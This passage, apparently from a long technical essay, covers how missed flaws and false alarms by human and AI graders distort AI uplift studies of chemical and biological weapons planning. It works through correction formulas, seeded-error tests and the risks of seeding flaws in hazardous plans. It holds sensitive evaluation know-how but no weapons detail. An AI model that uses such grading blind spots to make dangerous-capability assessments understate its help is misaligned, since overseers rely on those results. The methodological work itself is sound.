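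Overall scores can be uninformative even without any contradiction. In Alharbi's data, human reviewers gave clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clearly accepted papers 6.8. The two AI models read the text without figures and gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. Adding the figures raised both models' scores and lowered the share of errors they detected. Half of the text-only reviews also described figures the models had not received. Newer models may do better, but a developer shouldn't take a high mark as evidence that the AI grader found nothing wrong.

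### AI graders compared with people

The *BMJ* reviewers reported about 30% of the major errors in their test papers, and GPT-5.5 caught 71% of Litvak's planted errors. These figures don't show that GPT-5.5 is the better reviewer, because the papers and errors were different. The *BMJ* reviewers may also have left out problems they noticed, whereas GPT-5.5 made dozens of comments on each paper. A fair comparison would give people and AI models the same seeded documents.

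For *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, Gertz and colleagues (2024) planted 150 errors in 100 of 200 reports. GPT-4 found 83% of them. Two senior radiologists averaged 89%, two attending physicians averaged 80%, and so did two residents. The study is now of historical interest because GPT-4 dates from 2023. The errors included misspellings and confusions of left and right, which a careful reader can often find without much medical judgement. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-4 could have matched specialists on a subtle fatal flaw in a long protocol.

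Developers may instead validate an AI grader by comparing its scores with those of human graders on real submissions. This can make a useless grader look good when most verdicts are passes. In the Mythos Preview trial, the human participants' protocols received about 164 passes in 216 verdicts, so an AI grader that passed every gate without reading the protocols would have agreed with 76% of the verdicts. If protocols averaged 1.8 failures, Anthropic's threshold for notable performance, the same grader would agree with 90%. A measure such as Cohen's kappa would expose this grader, but it would not expose a grader that misses the same flaws as the human graders.

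AI models are better suited to checking reviews against a key of the planted errors. Zubeldia and colleagues used three models to decide whether each review had reported each planted error. A researcher who repeated the task for one paper, without seeing the models' decisions, reached the same decision in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the models had credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so they may slightly overcount detections. Correlations between the models were at least 0.90, but fell to between 0.32 and 0.58 when the models had to decide whether general complaints about a clean paper were justified. Without a key, a model has to judge the science itself, so specialists should still decide whether an unexpected complaint is a false alarm or a natural error.

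### Flaws that the rubric doesn't cover

A low detection rate may be caused by the rubric. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics register errors at all. The researchers took AI-written answers to medical questions and used another model to add one error to each. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented studies. An AI grader then scored the original and altered answers against the same rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers per pair, and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

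The researchers used the rubrics of three medical benchmarks. On all three, the most common result was a tie, meaning that the error made no difference to the score. They summarized each benchmark by giving a pair 1 point if the original answer scored higher, ½ for a tie and 0 if the altered answer scored higher. The average would be 0.5 if the rubric did not distinguish the answers at all. Let *W*, *T* and *L* be the shares of pairs that the original won, tied and lost. Then

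average = *W* + *T*/2, and because *W* + *T* + *L* = 1, *W* − *L* = 2 × average − 1

The best result was 0.599, on the HealthBench benchmark, which means the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost (*W* − *L* ≈ 0.20). The result was close to 0.5 on HealthBench Professional, whose rubrics have about two items per question, compared with eleven for HealthBench.

Two findings suggest that the ties were the fault of the rubrics, rather than of a weak grader overlooking errors that the rubrics cover. When Farrow and colleagues regraded some of the HealthBench answers with two other models, ties remained the most common result for each. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were also among the errors to which the rubrics were least sensitive, even though the clinicians largely agreed that these could change treatment. If a rubric awards points for recommending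 the right drug but has no item about the dose, a grader who follows it exactly will give a dangerous dose full marks.

An earlier test in the same paper compared general rubrics with detailed ones on 490 pairs of correct and incorrect answers. With general items, the results depended heavily on which model graded the answers, because the grader had to supply the medical knowledge. The differences between models shrank when the items named specific facts. When the researchers removed the fact-checking items from the most detailed rubrics, ties on the hardest errors rose from 3.6% to 39%. General items can cover flaws that nobody anticipated, but only if the grader knows enough to recognize them.

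These benchmarks score answers by adding up points, and nobody had verified that the original answers were free of errors. A gated rubric for protocols could do better, because one gate such as "assignment to treatment is unpredictable" covers many ways of assigning treatment wrongly. But it may still omit a requirement.

For human graders, experimenters can separate the two causes by asking the specialists who confirmed the seeded flaws to apply the rubric first. These specialists know what each flaw is and where it is. If even they can't find a gate that the flawed protocol fails, the rubric doesn't cover the flaw. Suppose it covers 30 of 40 seeded flaws, and ordinary graders fail the right gate for 21 of those 30 and for none of the others. Then

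overall detection = coverage × detection of covered flaws = 75% × 70% ≈ 53%

Better graders could raise the overall rate to 75% at most with this rubric. To go higher, the experimenters have to change the rubric.

### Using seeded errors to repair a rubric

The same seeded documents can show where the rubric needs a new gate. For the blood-pressure trial, the experimenters could proceed as follows:

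1. **Look for a gap.** The specialists apply the draft rubric to a protocol that follows patients for only six weeks, although preventing strokes takes years. Suppose it passes every gate.
2. **Write a gate that the protocol fails.** "Follow-up lasts at least five years" would wrongly fail a sound trial of a faster treatment. "Follow-up is long enough for the outcome to occur in enough patients" is better.
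3. **Check the gate on sound protocols.** If it fails any of them, the experimenters reword it.
4. **Repeat with other flaws, then test the rubric on new ones.** A rubric that its writers have revised until it covers forty known flaws will cover those forty, so only flaws that played no part in the revision can show how complete it is.

The third step is necessary because a new rubric item can cause false alarms. Farrow and colleagues added items describing the errors they had planted. The grader then caught 91% of the invented evidence and 62% of the treatment errors, but it also rejected many real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

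No list of gates will cover every flaw, so the researchers also tried checking answers without a rubric. Their program split each answer into claims and searched for evidence on each. In 380 pairs that had tied under the rubric, the program picked out the planted error as a claim to check 89% of the time and found it unsupported in 88% of those cases, so it caught about 78% of the planted errors overall. But it also found unsupported claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been real errors, since no one had verified the originals.

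A simpler safeguard for human graders is a final gate where they judge whether the plan would fail for any reason the other gates don't cover. It depends entirely on the grader's knowledge and patience, and a tired grader may pass plans automatically. Experimenters can test this gate by planting flaws that no other gate covers and counting how many graders fail the plan there because of the planted flaw.

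## Correcting an uplift result for missed flaws

Once a seeded-error experiment has measured how often graders catch flaws and how often they object to sound work, a developer can estimate how many fatal flaws the plans in its study actually contained. The algebra is simple, but it is hard to estimate both rates precisely enough and separately for each arm.

### The correction formula

Suppose a rubric has *G* gates, and the average protocol in one arm truly fails *t* of them. Graders catch a share *d* of the true failures, so they correctly fail *d* × *t* gates. They also wrongly fail a share *f* of the *G* − *t* sound gates. The average number of failures they report is therefore

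*o* = *d* × *t* + *f* × (*G* − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*o* − *f* × *G*) / (*d* − *f*)

The term *f* × *G* is the number of false alarms the graders would raise if every gate were sound. Each true failure adds *d* to the expected count but replaces a sound gate that would have added *f*, so the formula divides by *d* − *f*.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the same correction in 1978 for medical screening. A screening test misses some people who have the disease and flags some who don't, so the share of positive tests differs from the share of people who are ill. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, write it as

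true share = (positive share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the detection rate *d*, and specificity is 1 − *f*. Dividing *o* and *t* by *G* turns the formula for gates into this one, with gates in place of patients. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same formula for benchmark scores assigned by AI models. Those scores are usually reported uncorrected.

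### Correcting Anthropic's published means

In the Mythos Preview trial, participants averaged 4.3 critical failures out of 18 with that model and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic gives no detection rates for the graders, so the rates below are hypothetical.

Suppose the graders raised no false alarms and caught 90% of the flaws in the Opus 4.6 protocols, but only 60% of those in the Mythos Preview protocols. The corrected means are

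6.6 / 0.9 ≈ 7.3 and 4.3 / 0.6 ≈ 7.2

The apparent improvement of 2.3 failures nearly vanishes.

False alarms pull the estimate down. If the graders of the Mythos Preview protocols also failed 5% of the sound gates, the corrected mean would be

(4.3 − 0.05 × 18) / (0.6 − 0.05) ≈ 6.2

Missed flaws can also move a result across a threshold. If protocols actually average 3.0 failures and graders catch half of them, the study reports 1.5, which is below the 1.8 that Anthropic counts as notable.

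The same graders can make bad protocols look better than they are and good ones look worse. Lee and colleagues derive the point at which the two kinds of mistake cancel. For gates it is

*t* = *f* × *G* / (1 − *d* + *f*)

With *d* = 60% and *f* = 5%, the count is correct on average when a protocol has 2.0 true failures. Graders count too few failures in protocols with more than that and too many in protocols with fewer. A developer therefore can't assume that missed flaws are still the main source of error once a model's protocols are nearly sound.

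### Which errors overstate an AI system's help

The direction of the error depends on what the developer compares the AI arm with. The table covers the case where protocols in the AI arm truly have fewer failures than those in the control arm.

| Grading error | Compared with a fixed threshold | Compared with the control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, equally common in both arms | Overstates the help | Understates the reduction in failures |
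| False alarms, equally common in both arms | Understates the help | Understates the reduction in failures |
| Misses, more common in the AI arm | Overstates | Usually overstates |
| False alarms, more common in the AI arm | Understates | Understates |

When both arms have the same *d* and *f*, the false alarms expected from an all-sound protocol cancel in the comparison, and

observed difference = (*d* − *f*) × true difference

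At 60% and 5%, an observed difference of 2.3 failures would mean a true difference of about 4.2. Misses shared by both arms therefore make plans look closer to working and the AI system's contribution look smaller. The third row includes the word "usually" because this shrinkage can outweigh a small difference in misses between the arms.

A good overall accuracy score doesn't show that the rates are equal. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) studied how often six AI models made unsupported claims about invented cities, films and scientists when given different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer labelled the answers with an overall *F*₁ score of 0.916, where 1 is perfect. Yet its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% for one prompt to 33.3% for another. The differences between these rates were not statistically significant, with 48 answers per prompt. But on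 300 matched cases, the difference in unsupported claims between two prompts was 9.3 percentage points by the scorer's labels and 2.3 by the reference rater's. The reference rater was itself an AI model, so the true difference remains unknown.

Correcting both arms with the same pair of rates can be worse than not correcting at all. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had an AI judge mark two models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but the judge was much worse at telling that model's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's raw verdicts put the more accurate model 12.7 points behind, and correction with shared rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. Correction with separate rates gave a difference of −0.2 points, with an interval from −63.5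 to 52.8. That interval included the true difference but was too wide to show which model was more accurate.

### How uncertain the corrected number is

Suppose graders catch 12 of 20 seeded flaws. The estimated detection rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If there are no false alarms, a reported mean of 4.3 failures could correspond to a true mean of 5.5 to 11.1. That range ignores sampling error in the 4.3, which comes from only twelve participants.

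Edwards and colleagues give a variance formula that combines the sources of uncertainty. For gates, it becomes

Var(*t*) ≈ [Var(*o*) + *t*² × *d*(1 − *d*)/*m* + (*G* − *t*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*r*] / (*d* − *f*)²

where *m* is the number of seeded flaws and *r* the number of sound gates in the test. Take the corrected mean of 6.2, with *d* = 60% from 20 seeds and *f* = 5% from the 340 sound gates in the same 20 protocols. If the reported counts of the twelve participants had a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% interval for *t* would be about 3.3 to 9.1. The detection rate accounts for more than two thirds of the variance. Doubling the number of participants would narrow the margin from 2.9 to 2.7, whereas doubling the number of test protocols would narrow it to 2.3.

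This interval is only a rough guide. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that intervals built on Rogan and Gladen's normal approximation perform poorly, and that several alternatives treat the error rates as known. With 20 seeds, treating them as known would be a serious mistake. A bootstrap is safer. The experimenters repeatedly resample both the study's protocols and the seeded-error test, recalculate *t* each time, and take the middle 95% of the values.

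The false-alarm rate matters more when true failures are rare. Edwards and colleagues correct a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from estimating the test's specificity on only 32 people without HIV. In an uplift study, an error of five percentage points in *f* moves the expected count for an 18-gate protocol by up to 0.9, which is half of Anthropic's 1.8 mark. Gated rubrics make this error easy to reduce, because every test protocol contains many sound gates on which to measure *f*.

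#### Repeated use of the same flaws and graders

Five graders who each read the same 20 flaws produce 100 verdicts, but these contain less information than verdicts on 100 different flaws, because all five graders will probably catch an obvious flaw. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) gives an example from AI code review. The system caught planted defects in 22 of 24 attempts under one set-up and 14 of 24 under another, a significant difference if the attempts are treated as independent (*p* = 0.017). But the 24 attempts were three runs on each of eight defective programs, and the runs on a program mostly agreed. When Kwon treated the programs as the independent units instead, *p* rose to 0.0625, and more runs on the same eight programs would not have solved the problem.

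A standard formula converts correlated verdicts into an equivalent number of independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply it to panels of auditors. If *k* graders read each of *m* flaws, and their verdicts on the same flaw have correlation *ρ*, then

effective number of verdicts = *m* × *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*]

If five graders each review the same 20 flaws, and verdicts on the same flaw have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 verdicts provide as much information as about 45 independent ones. The margin of error around a 60% detection rate is then 14 percentage points, compared with 10 for 100 independent verdicts. Adding graders without adding flaws could raise the equivalent number of independent verdicts to at most 20/0.3, or about 67.

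The *BMJ* data also implied that detection rates vary between reviewers, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. If three graders take the seeded-error test and three others grade the study, the choice of test graders alone gives a margin of error of about 18 points, no matter how many flaws each one reads.

Researchers who study radiologists face the same choice between more cases and more readers. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* explains that once a radiologist has read 20 cases, researchers learn more by giving those cases to another radiologist than by giving the first one 20 more. That advice suits researchers who want to generalize to all radiologists, but a developer correcting one study mostly wants to know about the graders it used, so it should test those graders and spend the remaining effort on different flaws.

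#### How many seeds are enough

For independent verdicts, the number of seeds needed for a margin of *w* on either side of the detection rate is about

*m* = 1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*) / *w*²

*A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* (Malhotra and Indrayan, 2010) provides a chart for reading off sample sizes. The table shows the effect on a reported mean of 4.3, given an expected detection rate of 60% and no false alarms.

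| Seeded flaws | Margin for *d* | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | ±20 points | 5.4 to 10.8 |
| 41 | ±15 points | 5.7 to 9.6 |
| 93 | ±10 points | 6.1 to 8.6 |
| 369 | ±5 points | 6.6 to 7.8 |

About 90 seeds seems a reasonable target for one arm. With one flaw per document, and at the *BMJ* reviewers' average of 110 minutes per paper, 90 seeds would take roughly 170 hours of reading. A study that needs separate rates for two arms needs twice as much reading, plus an allowance for correlated verdicts.

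A test with few seeded flaws may not show whether the two arms differ. Suppose graders catch 60% of the flaws in both the Opus 4.6 and the Mythos Preview protocols, so the corrected means are 11.0 and 7.2. If each rate comes from 20 seeded flaws, the interval for the difference between these means runs from about −0.9 to 8.5, even if the two published means are exact. With 93 seeded flaws per arm, it runs from 1.7 to 6.0.

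Crayton's correction shows the same loss of precision with real data. With 48 checked answers per prompt, it estimated a difference of 3.2 points (interval −14.6 to 19.7). The reference rater's labels for every answer gave a difference of 7.0 points (interval 2.1 to 11.8). Crayton also estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between two false-alarm rates of around 20% to 30% would take about 292 sound items per arm.

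### What a panel of graders adds

Several graders will catch more flaws than one, but how many more depends on whether they miss the same ones. If each of three graders catches 60% of flaws and their misses are independent, all three miss a given flaw with probability 0.4³, or about 6%, so at least one catches it about 94% of the time.

Now suppose that a fifth of the flaws are invisible to everyone and each grader catches 75% of the rest. Each still catches 60% overall, so testing the graders one at a time would reveal no difference from the previous case. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula for this from reliability engineering. If *γ* is the share that everyone misses for a common reason, and *q* is each grader's chance of missing one of the other flaws, then

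share missed by all *k* graders = *γ* + (1 − *γ*) × *q*ᵏ

With *γ* = 0.2, *q* = 0.25 and three graders, the panel misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³, or about 21%, of the flaws and catches about 79%. Adding more graders with the same blind spot could not raise the catch rate above 80%.

There is good evidence that people who work separately still tend to fail on the same cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than independence predicts. AI graders also miss the same flaws. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), repeated readings by three families of AI models never flagged 57 of 110 defective items. With more readings, six families and slightly longer instructions for one auditor, the number of missed items fell to 32.

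Some of those flaws may have been very hard to see rather than invisible. A flaw that a reader catches 5% of the time has a 36% chance of being missed in all of twenty independent readings. The distinction hardly matters for a panel of three people, who would very likely miss the flaw either way.

The rule for combining the panel's verdicts changes both rates. The table assumes that each grader wrongly fails 5% of sound gates and that these false alarms are independent.

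| Rule for failing a gate | Detection, independent misses | Detection, shared blind spot | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| Any of three graders fails it | 94% | 79% | 14% |
| At least two of three fail it | 65% | 68% | 0.7% |

If a single objection is enough to fail a gate, a flawless 18-gate protocol gets an average of 2.6 failures, which is above Anthropic's 1.8 mark. A majority rule almost eliminates false alarms but barely improves detection. Graders who discuss their verdicts may do better or worse than expected under either rule. The experimenters should therefore give the seeded documents to the whole panel, have it reach verdicts exactly as in the study, and use the panel's own *d* and *f* in the correction.

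### When the correction misleads

The correction assumes that graders catch natural flaws as often as seeded ones. If they catch natural flaws only three quarters as often, a 60% detection rate measured on seeded flaws implies a 45% rate for natural flaws, and the corrected mean for Mythos Preview is 9.6 instead of 7.2.

Instead of using seeds, experimenters can have a specialist panel recheck a random sample of the real protocols with no time limit. Suppose the ordinary graders reported an average of 4.5 failures in the sampled protocols and the panel found 7.0. Adding the difference of 2.5 to the arm's reported mean of 4.3 gives a corrected mean of 6.8. Statisticians call the general method prediction-powered inference. In Fiedler's biology example, a refined version recovered the correct direction of the difference but put its size at 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Lee and colleagues warn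 that the method becomes biased if the checked sample differs from the rest. Seeded documents can't serve as that sample, because the experimenters decide how many flaws they contain.

#### When *d* is close to *f*

If graders object to sound gates almost as often as to flawed ones, their verdicts barely help identify the flawed gates, and the formula divides by a number near zero. Suppose graders catch 30% of flaws (*d*) and have a false-alarm rate of 20% (*f*). The formula then corrects a reported mean of 4.3 to 7.0. With a false-alarm rate of 18%, the corrected mean would be 8.8, and with 22%, it would be about 4.3. No realistic seeded-error test could distinguish those three rates. Fiedler recommends reporting *d* − *f*, known as Youden's *J*, with its confidence interval for each arm, and weakening the conclusion when *J* is low.

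The formula can also produce a negative corrected mean, which is impossible for a count of failures. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, this would happen to an arm that averages 1.5 reported failures, because even flawless protocols should average 1.8. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative values to zero when it applies the correction to an AI model's judgements of whether two review comments are similar. This is harmless when chance has pushed a small number slightly below zero, but a clearly negative result is a sign that the measured rates don't apply to the study, and replacing it with zero hides the problem.

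A reported mean of zero is also uninformative because, with no false alarms, zero divided by any detection rate is still zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports this problem with an AI judge that found no failures in a batch of conversations with transaction agents, and concludes that only independent human data could show how many there were. It also warns against mixing units, since its detection rate applied to patterns of failure and its counts to single turns of a conversation. Similarly, in an uplift study, a detection rate for whole protocols can't correct a count of failed gates.

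#### Rates that differ by type of flaw

An average detection rate can mislead even if the graders treat both arms identically. Suppose they catch 80% of textbook flaws and 20% of unfamiliar ones, and the AI system helps participants avoid only the textbook flaws.

| | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| True textbook flaws | 4 | 1 |
| True unfamiliar flaws | 4 | 4 |
| True total | 8 | 5 |
| Reported total | 4.0 | 1.6 |
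| Corrected with an average rate of 50% | 8.0 | 3.2 |

The average rate comes from a test with equal numbers of both types. It gives the right answer for the control arm, whose flaws have the same mix, but exaggerates the AI system's help by more than half. Correcting each type separately solves the problem. In the AI arm, the graders report 0.8 failures of each type, so dividing by the detection rates of 80% and 20% gives a corrected total of 0.8/0.8 + 0.8/0.2 = 5. This method requires a separate detection rate for each type, and a rate as low as 20% takes many seeds to estimate well enough to divide by.

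The prevalence effect could cause a similar problem. If the AI system really helped, documents in the AI arm would contain fewer flaws, so a detection rate measured on documents full of errors would be too high for that arm.

#### Single protocols

The correction applies to averages and doesn't identify which plans contain the missed flaws. This matters because a developer may care most about the best plan. Suppose 10% of protocols are truly sound, 20% have one fatal flaw and 70% have two. Graders catch each flaw 60% of the time and raise no false alarms. They pass every gate in all of the sound protocols, 40% of those with one flaw and 16% of those with two. Of the protocols that pass every gate, only

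0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.16) ≈ 34%

would work. A protocol with a perfect score needs a second, slower reading before anyone treats it as evidence that a novice can write a working plan.

### Reporting a range of plausible results

A developer with no seeded-error test, or only a small one, does not know *d* and *f* precisely enough to justify reporting a single corrected number. A sensitivity analysis is better. The developer chooses plausible ranges for *d* and *f* in each arm, calculates the result for every combination of values, and reports which conclusions hold in all of them.

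The ranges have to be wide. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) found that software inspections caught between 8.5% and 92.7% of defects, with a median of 30%. The published counts narrow the ranges slightly because, as Edwards and colleagues point out, some error rates are incompatible with the observed data. Graders who report 6.6 failures in 18 gates, with few false alarms, must be catching at least 37% of the true failures, because a lower rate would imply more than 18 true failures. For 4.3 reported failures, the minimum is 24%.

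The next table gives the corrected difference between the two groups (Opus 4.6 minus Mythos Preview), assuming no false alarms. A positive number means the Mythos Preview protocols were better.

| Detection rate for Opus 4.6 protocols | Mythos Preview at 50% | Mythos Preview at 70% | Mythos Preview at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 90% | −1.3 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

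The improvement disappears if graders detect flaws in Mythos Preview protocols at about 65% (4.3/6.6) of the rate for Opus 4.6 protocols. The imbalance was larger in the experiment by Emerson, Warme and colleagues, where reviewers found about half as many errors in the positive version of a paper. But both groups in Anthropic's comparison had help from an AI model, so a gap that large seems less likely between them than between an AI arm and an internet-only arm.

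Crayton uses two other checks that need no measured rates. One is to count how many verdicts would have to change to erase a result. To raise the Mythos Preview mean from 4.3 to 6.6, graders would have to find 28 more failures across twelve protocols, or about one in six of the gates they passed. The other is an error budget, which assumes that the reported failure rate in each arm could be wrong by up to, say, five percentage points. For 18 gates, that allows an error of 0.9 failures per arm, so with an observed difference of 2.3, the true difference could be anywhere from 0.5 to 4.1.

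The same correction is needed when comparing a result with a threshold. Suppose a future model's arm averages 1.5 reported failures, and the developer believes that *d* is between 50% and 80% and *f* is between 0% and 5%. The corrected mean could be anywhere from 0.8 to 3.0, so it could fall on either side of the 1.8 threshold. A developer that wants to avoid underestimating a model should treat the threshold as reached if any plausible combination of *d* and *f* puts the true mean below 1.8.

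By that standard, Anthropic's conclusion about the 4.3 is fairly robust to grading errors. Missed flaws can't undermine it, because they would mean that the protocols were worse than reported. Only false alarms could put the true mean below 1.8. For that to happen, the graders would have to have failed more than 15% of the sound gates, even if they caught every real flaw.

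## Running the test on hazardous material

To correct an uplift result, a developer needs to know how many flaws its graders catch in dangerous plans. No published uplift study seems to have planted flaws to measure this. Anthropic and Reflection AI report no such test for the trials described earlier, nor does Amazon for a much larger study it published in July 2026. A less prominent study may have done it, and developers may run such tests without publishing them.

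Risk determinations rely heavily on human judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, concludes that Anthropic's finding on novel weapons depends mostly on how the model performed in exercises with people.

### What two frameworks ask about graders

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Three of its 28 criteria are about human graders. A report should state the graders' number, qualifications and affiliations, and how the developer recruited them. It should describe their instructions, state whether they graded blind and how many graded each item, and explain how the developer settled disagreements. It should also give the level of agreement between graders, preferably as a statistic such as Cohen's kappa.

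None of the three criteria covers how often the graders were right. The standard includes a check on whether the developer compared an automated grader with human experts or another automated grader, but no equivalent check on the experts. A developer could meet all three criteria with a panel whose members agree closely because they miss the same flaws.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard for question-and-answer benchmarks and warn that it is not sufficient for uplift studies. Their preliminary guidance on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them, covers the task, the participants, the comparison groups and participants' skill with AI, but has no section on graders. Adding a criterion on whether the developer tested the graders on known flaws, and with what result, would fill this gap.

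Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for deciding whether a model helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and applies them to plans by 527 participants. Two technical experts and two specialists in the operations of groups that plan such attacks rated each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. If two ratings differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or 30 points on a percentage scale, another expert joined as adjudicator. The researchers then averaged the ratings. However, graders who overlook the same fatal flaw will give similar ratings, so no adjudicator will read the plan.

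Missed flaws could also produce a false finding of uplift. Gupta and colleagues call uplift material only if a rating rises by at least 10% of its scale and the rise is statistically significant, both for plans written with the model and for plans revised with it. Suppose every plan has one fatal flaw, and a grader who notices it lowers their estimate of the chance of success by 50 percentage points. If graders notice the flaw in 60% of the unassisted plans and 40% of the assisted ones, the assisted plans score 10 points higher on average without being any better.

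Technical graders had to account for missing or inaccurate steps in their ratings, but they did not have to identify those steps or explain what was wrong. This saves time and keeps lists of corrections out of the records, but it makes a seeded-error test harder to score. If a seeded plan gets a low rating, experimenters can't tell whether the grader noticed the planted flaw or disliked something else. They could compare average ratings for the same stage with and without the flaw, but a small drop might mean that a few graders noticed it, or that all of them did and thought it minor.

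Gupta and colleagues mention a "calibration test" once, in a table of recommendations, without describing it. The phrase seems to be about the quality of participants' plans rather than graders' accuracy.

### Why a seeded plan is dangerous

Adding one fatal flaw to a sound document, and using the original as a clean control, is the best design for clinical trial protocols but the worst for weapons plans. Correcting the flaw would produce a working plan, and the clean control already is one. In the Mythos Preview trial, no participant produced a complete protocol, so experimenters who wrote a sound version as a base document would create something more dangerous than anything the trial had collected.

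The seed key makes this worse, because for a dangerous plan each entry would be a repair instruction.

If several versions of the document exist, someone could use them to recover the original even if the key is locked away. Suppose one version of the blood-pressure protocol has predictable allocation, another has a follow-up that is too short, and a third uses different stroke tests for the two groups. Every passage is sound in at least two of the three versions, so anyone who obtained all three could rebuild the original by choosing the majority wording, without any medical knowledge. Comparing just two versions would show where their flaws are.

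Graders' comments can also leak corrections. "Keep the allocation list away from the nurses" is an excellent comment on a clinical trial because it tells the author what to do. Ordinary grading already produces some such comments, and a seeded-error test that rewards explanations would produce more.

### Three kinds of test document

Experimenters can reduce these risks by changing what they plant the flaws in. Each option gives up some validity.

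| Test document | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | What validity it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless document from the same field | No dangerous plan or key comes into existence | General techniques that dangerous work may share | Graders may perform differently on hazardous plans |
| Isolated fragment of a hazardous plan | No test document contains the whole plan | The hazardous step itself, its correction, and the chance of reassembly | Flaws that involve several steps, and the work of searching a long document |
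| Existing submission with one more flaw | No plan becomes more workable than it was | The original submission, and confirmation that one of its steps was right | Performance on plans that are sound or nearly sound |

#### Harmless documents

The first option is to seed errors in ordinary laboratory protocols that have about as many dependent steps as the real submissions and, where possible, use similar techniques. Because these protocols are harmless, someone can carry them out to check that the clean version works and the seeded one fails, which provides much better evidence than a panel's opinion.

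*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) used a harmless stand-in to study practical skill. Ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine procedure with bacteria. Five could use an AI model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. A technician had already completed the procedure with the same materials. The researchers argue that a good stand-in should be safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective, in that order of importance.

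These criteria carry over to grading tests with small changes. "Resolving" meant that few people could finish the task without AI. The researchers' own task fell short because volunteers without AI mostly completed it, though with some help from an expert. A grading test resolves little if every grader catches every flaw. "Segmented" meant that participants could attempt each part even after failing the one before, and gates serve the same purpose in a grading test. To be "objective", a test should use a fixed scoring rule rather than an observer's impression. "Safe" and "representative" conflict, because a protocol that closely resembles the hazardous one also teaches more about it. The researchers put safety first, so experimenters who follow them will have to accept a less representative test.

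Experimenters can also use real flaws. Li and colleagues collected 259 protocols with real defects from iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology, and experts paired each with a corrected version. The experts kept only protocols with an identifiable main defect and a defensible correction, so the collection omits messier failures. But students' mistakes probably resemble those of participants in an uplift study more than a specialist's invented flaws do.

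#### Isolated fragments

The second option is to show graders one passage at a time, with and without a flaw. This protects a plan only if the hard part is combining the steps. If one step is the main obstacle, a correct description of that step is dangerous on its own.

Fragments are also unsafe if together they cover most of a plan. Romero-Severson and colleagues make a similar point about laboratory tasks, which aren't safe if their harmless materials become hazardous when combined, even if the instructions never combine them. Experimenters should therefore take fragments from different plans, leave gaps between them, and give each grader only a few.

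Testing graders on fragments tends to overstate detection, since the grader knows that any flaw must be in the few lines in front of her. It also excludes flaws that appear only when a reader compares distant passages, such as a trial plan that lists strokes as an outcome but schedules no visit late enough to record them. Excluding these flaws matters less for a study like Amazon's, where graders rate each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded. But those graders also rate the whole plan, and fragments can't test that judgement.

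#### Submissions made worse

The third option starts with a participant's plan that already fails. The experimenters add another flaw to a step that was correct. If the altered plan and its key leaked together, a reader could restore only the participant's failed plan. The reader would also learn that the original step was correct, which is a smaller disclosure but still a reason to keep the key secure.

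Running the test on hazardous material keeps the real subject, format and style, so experimenters can hide the test documents among the study's own submissions. But this option cannot provide a document that is sound throughout, so they have to measure false alarms on individual gates that specialists have confirmed as sound.

The usual test of fatality also needs adjusting, since the plan would fail even without the added flaw. The specialists have to ask whether that flaw would ruin the plan if everything else were repaired. A grader who has already found three fatal flaws may also read the rest less carefully, so detection could be lower than in a better plan. Some submissions are too poor to use because they have no passed indicator to spoil, as with the 17 of 20 protocols that scored zero in the Beam trial. The Mythos Preview protocols passed about 14 of 18 gates on average, so they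 would offer many passed gates to spoil.

A study could reasonably use harmless documents for most of its test and a few worsened submissions to check whether the result carries over. Fragments seem worth using only when graders judge each stage separately and no single stage is sensitive.

### From harmless documents to hazardous ones

A harmless test supports a claim about hazardous plans only through an argument with several premises:

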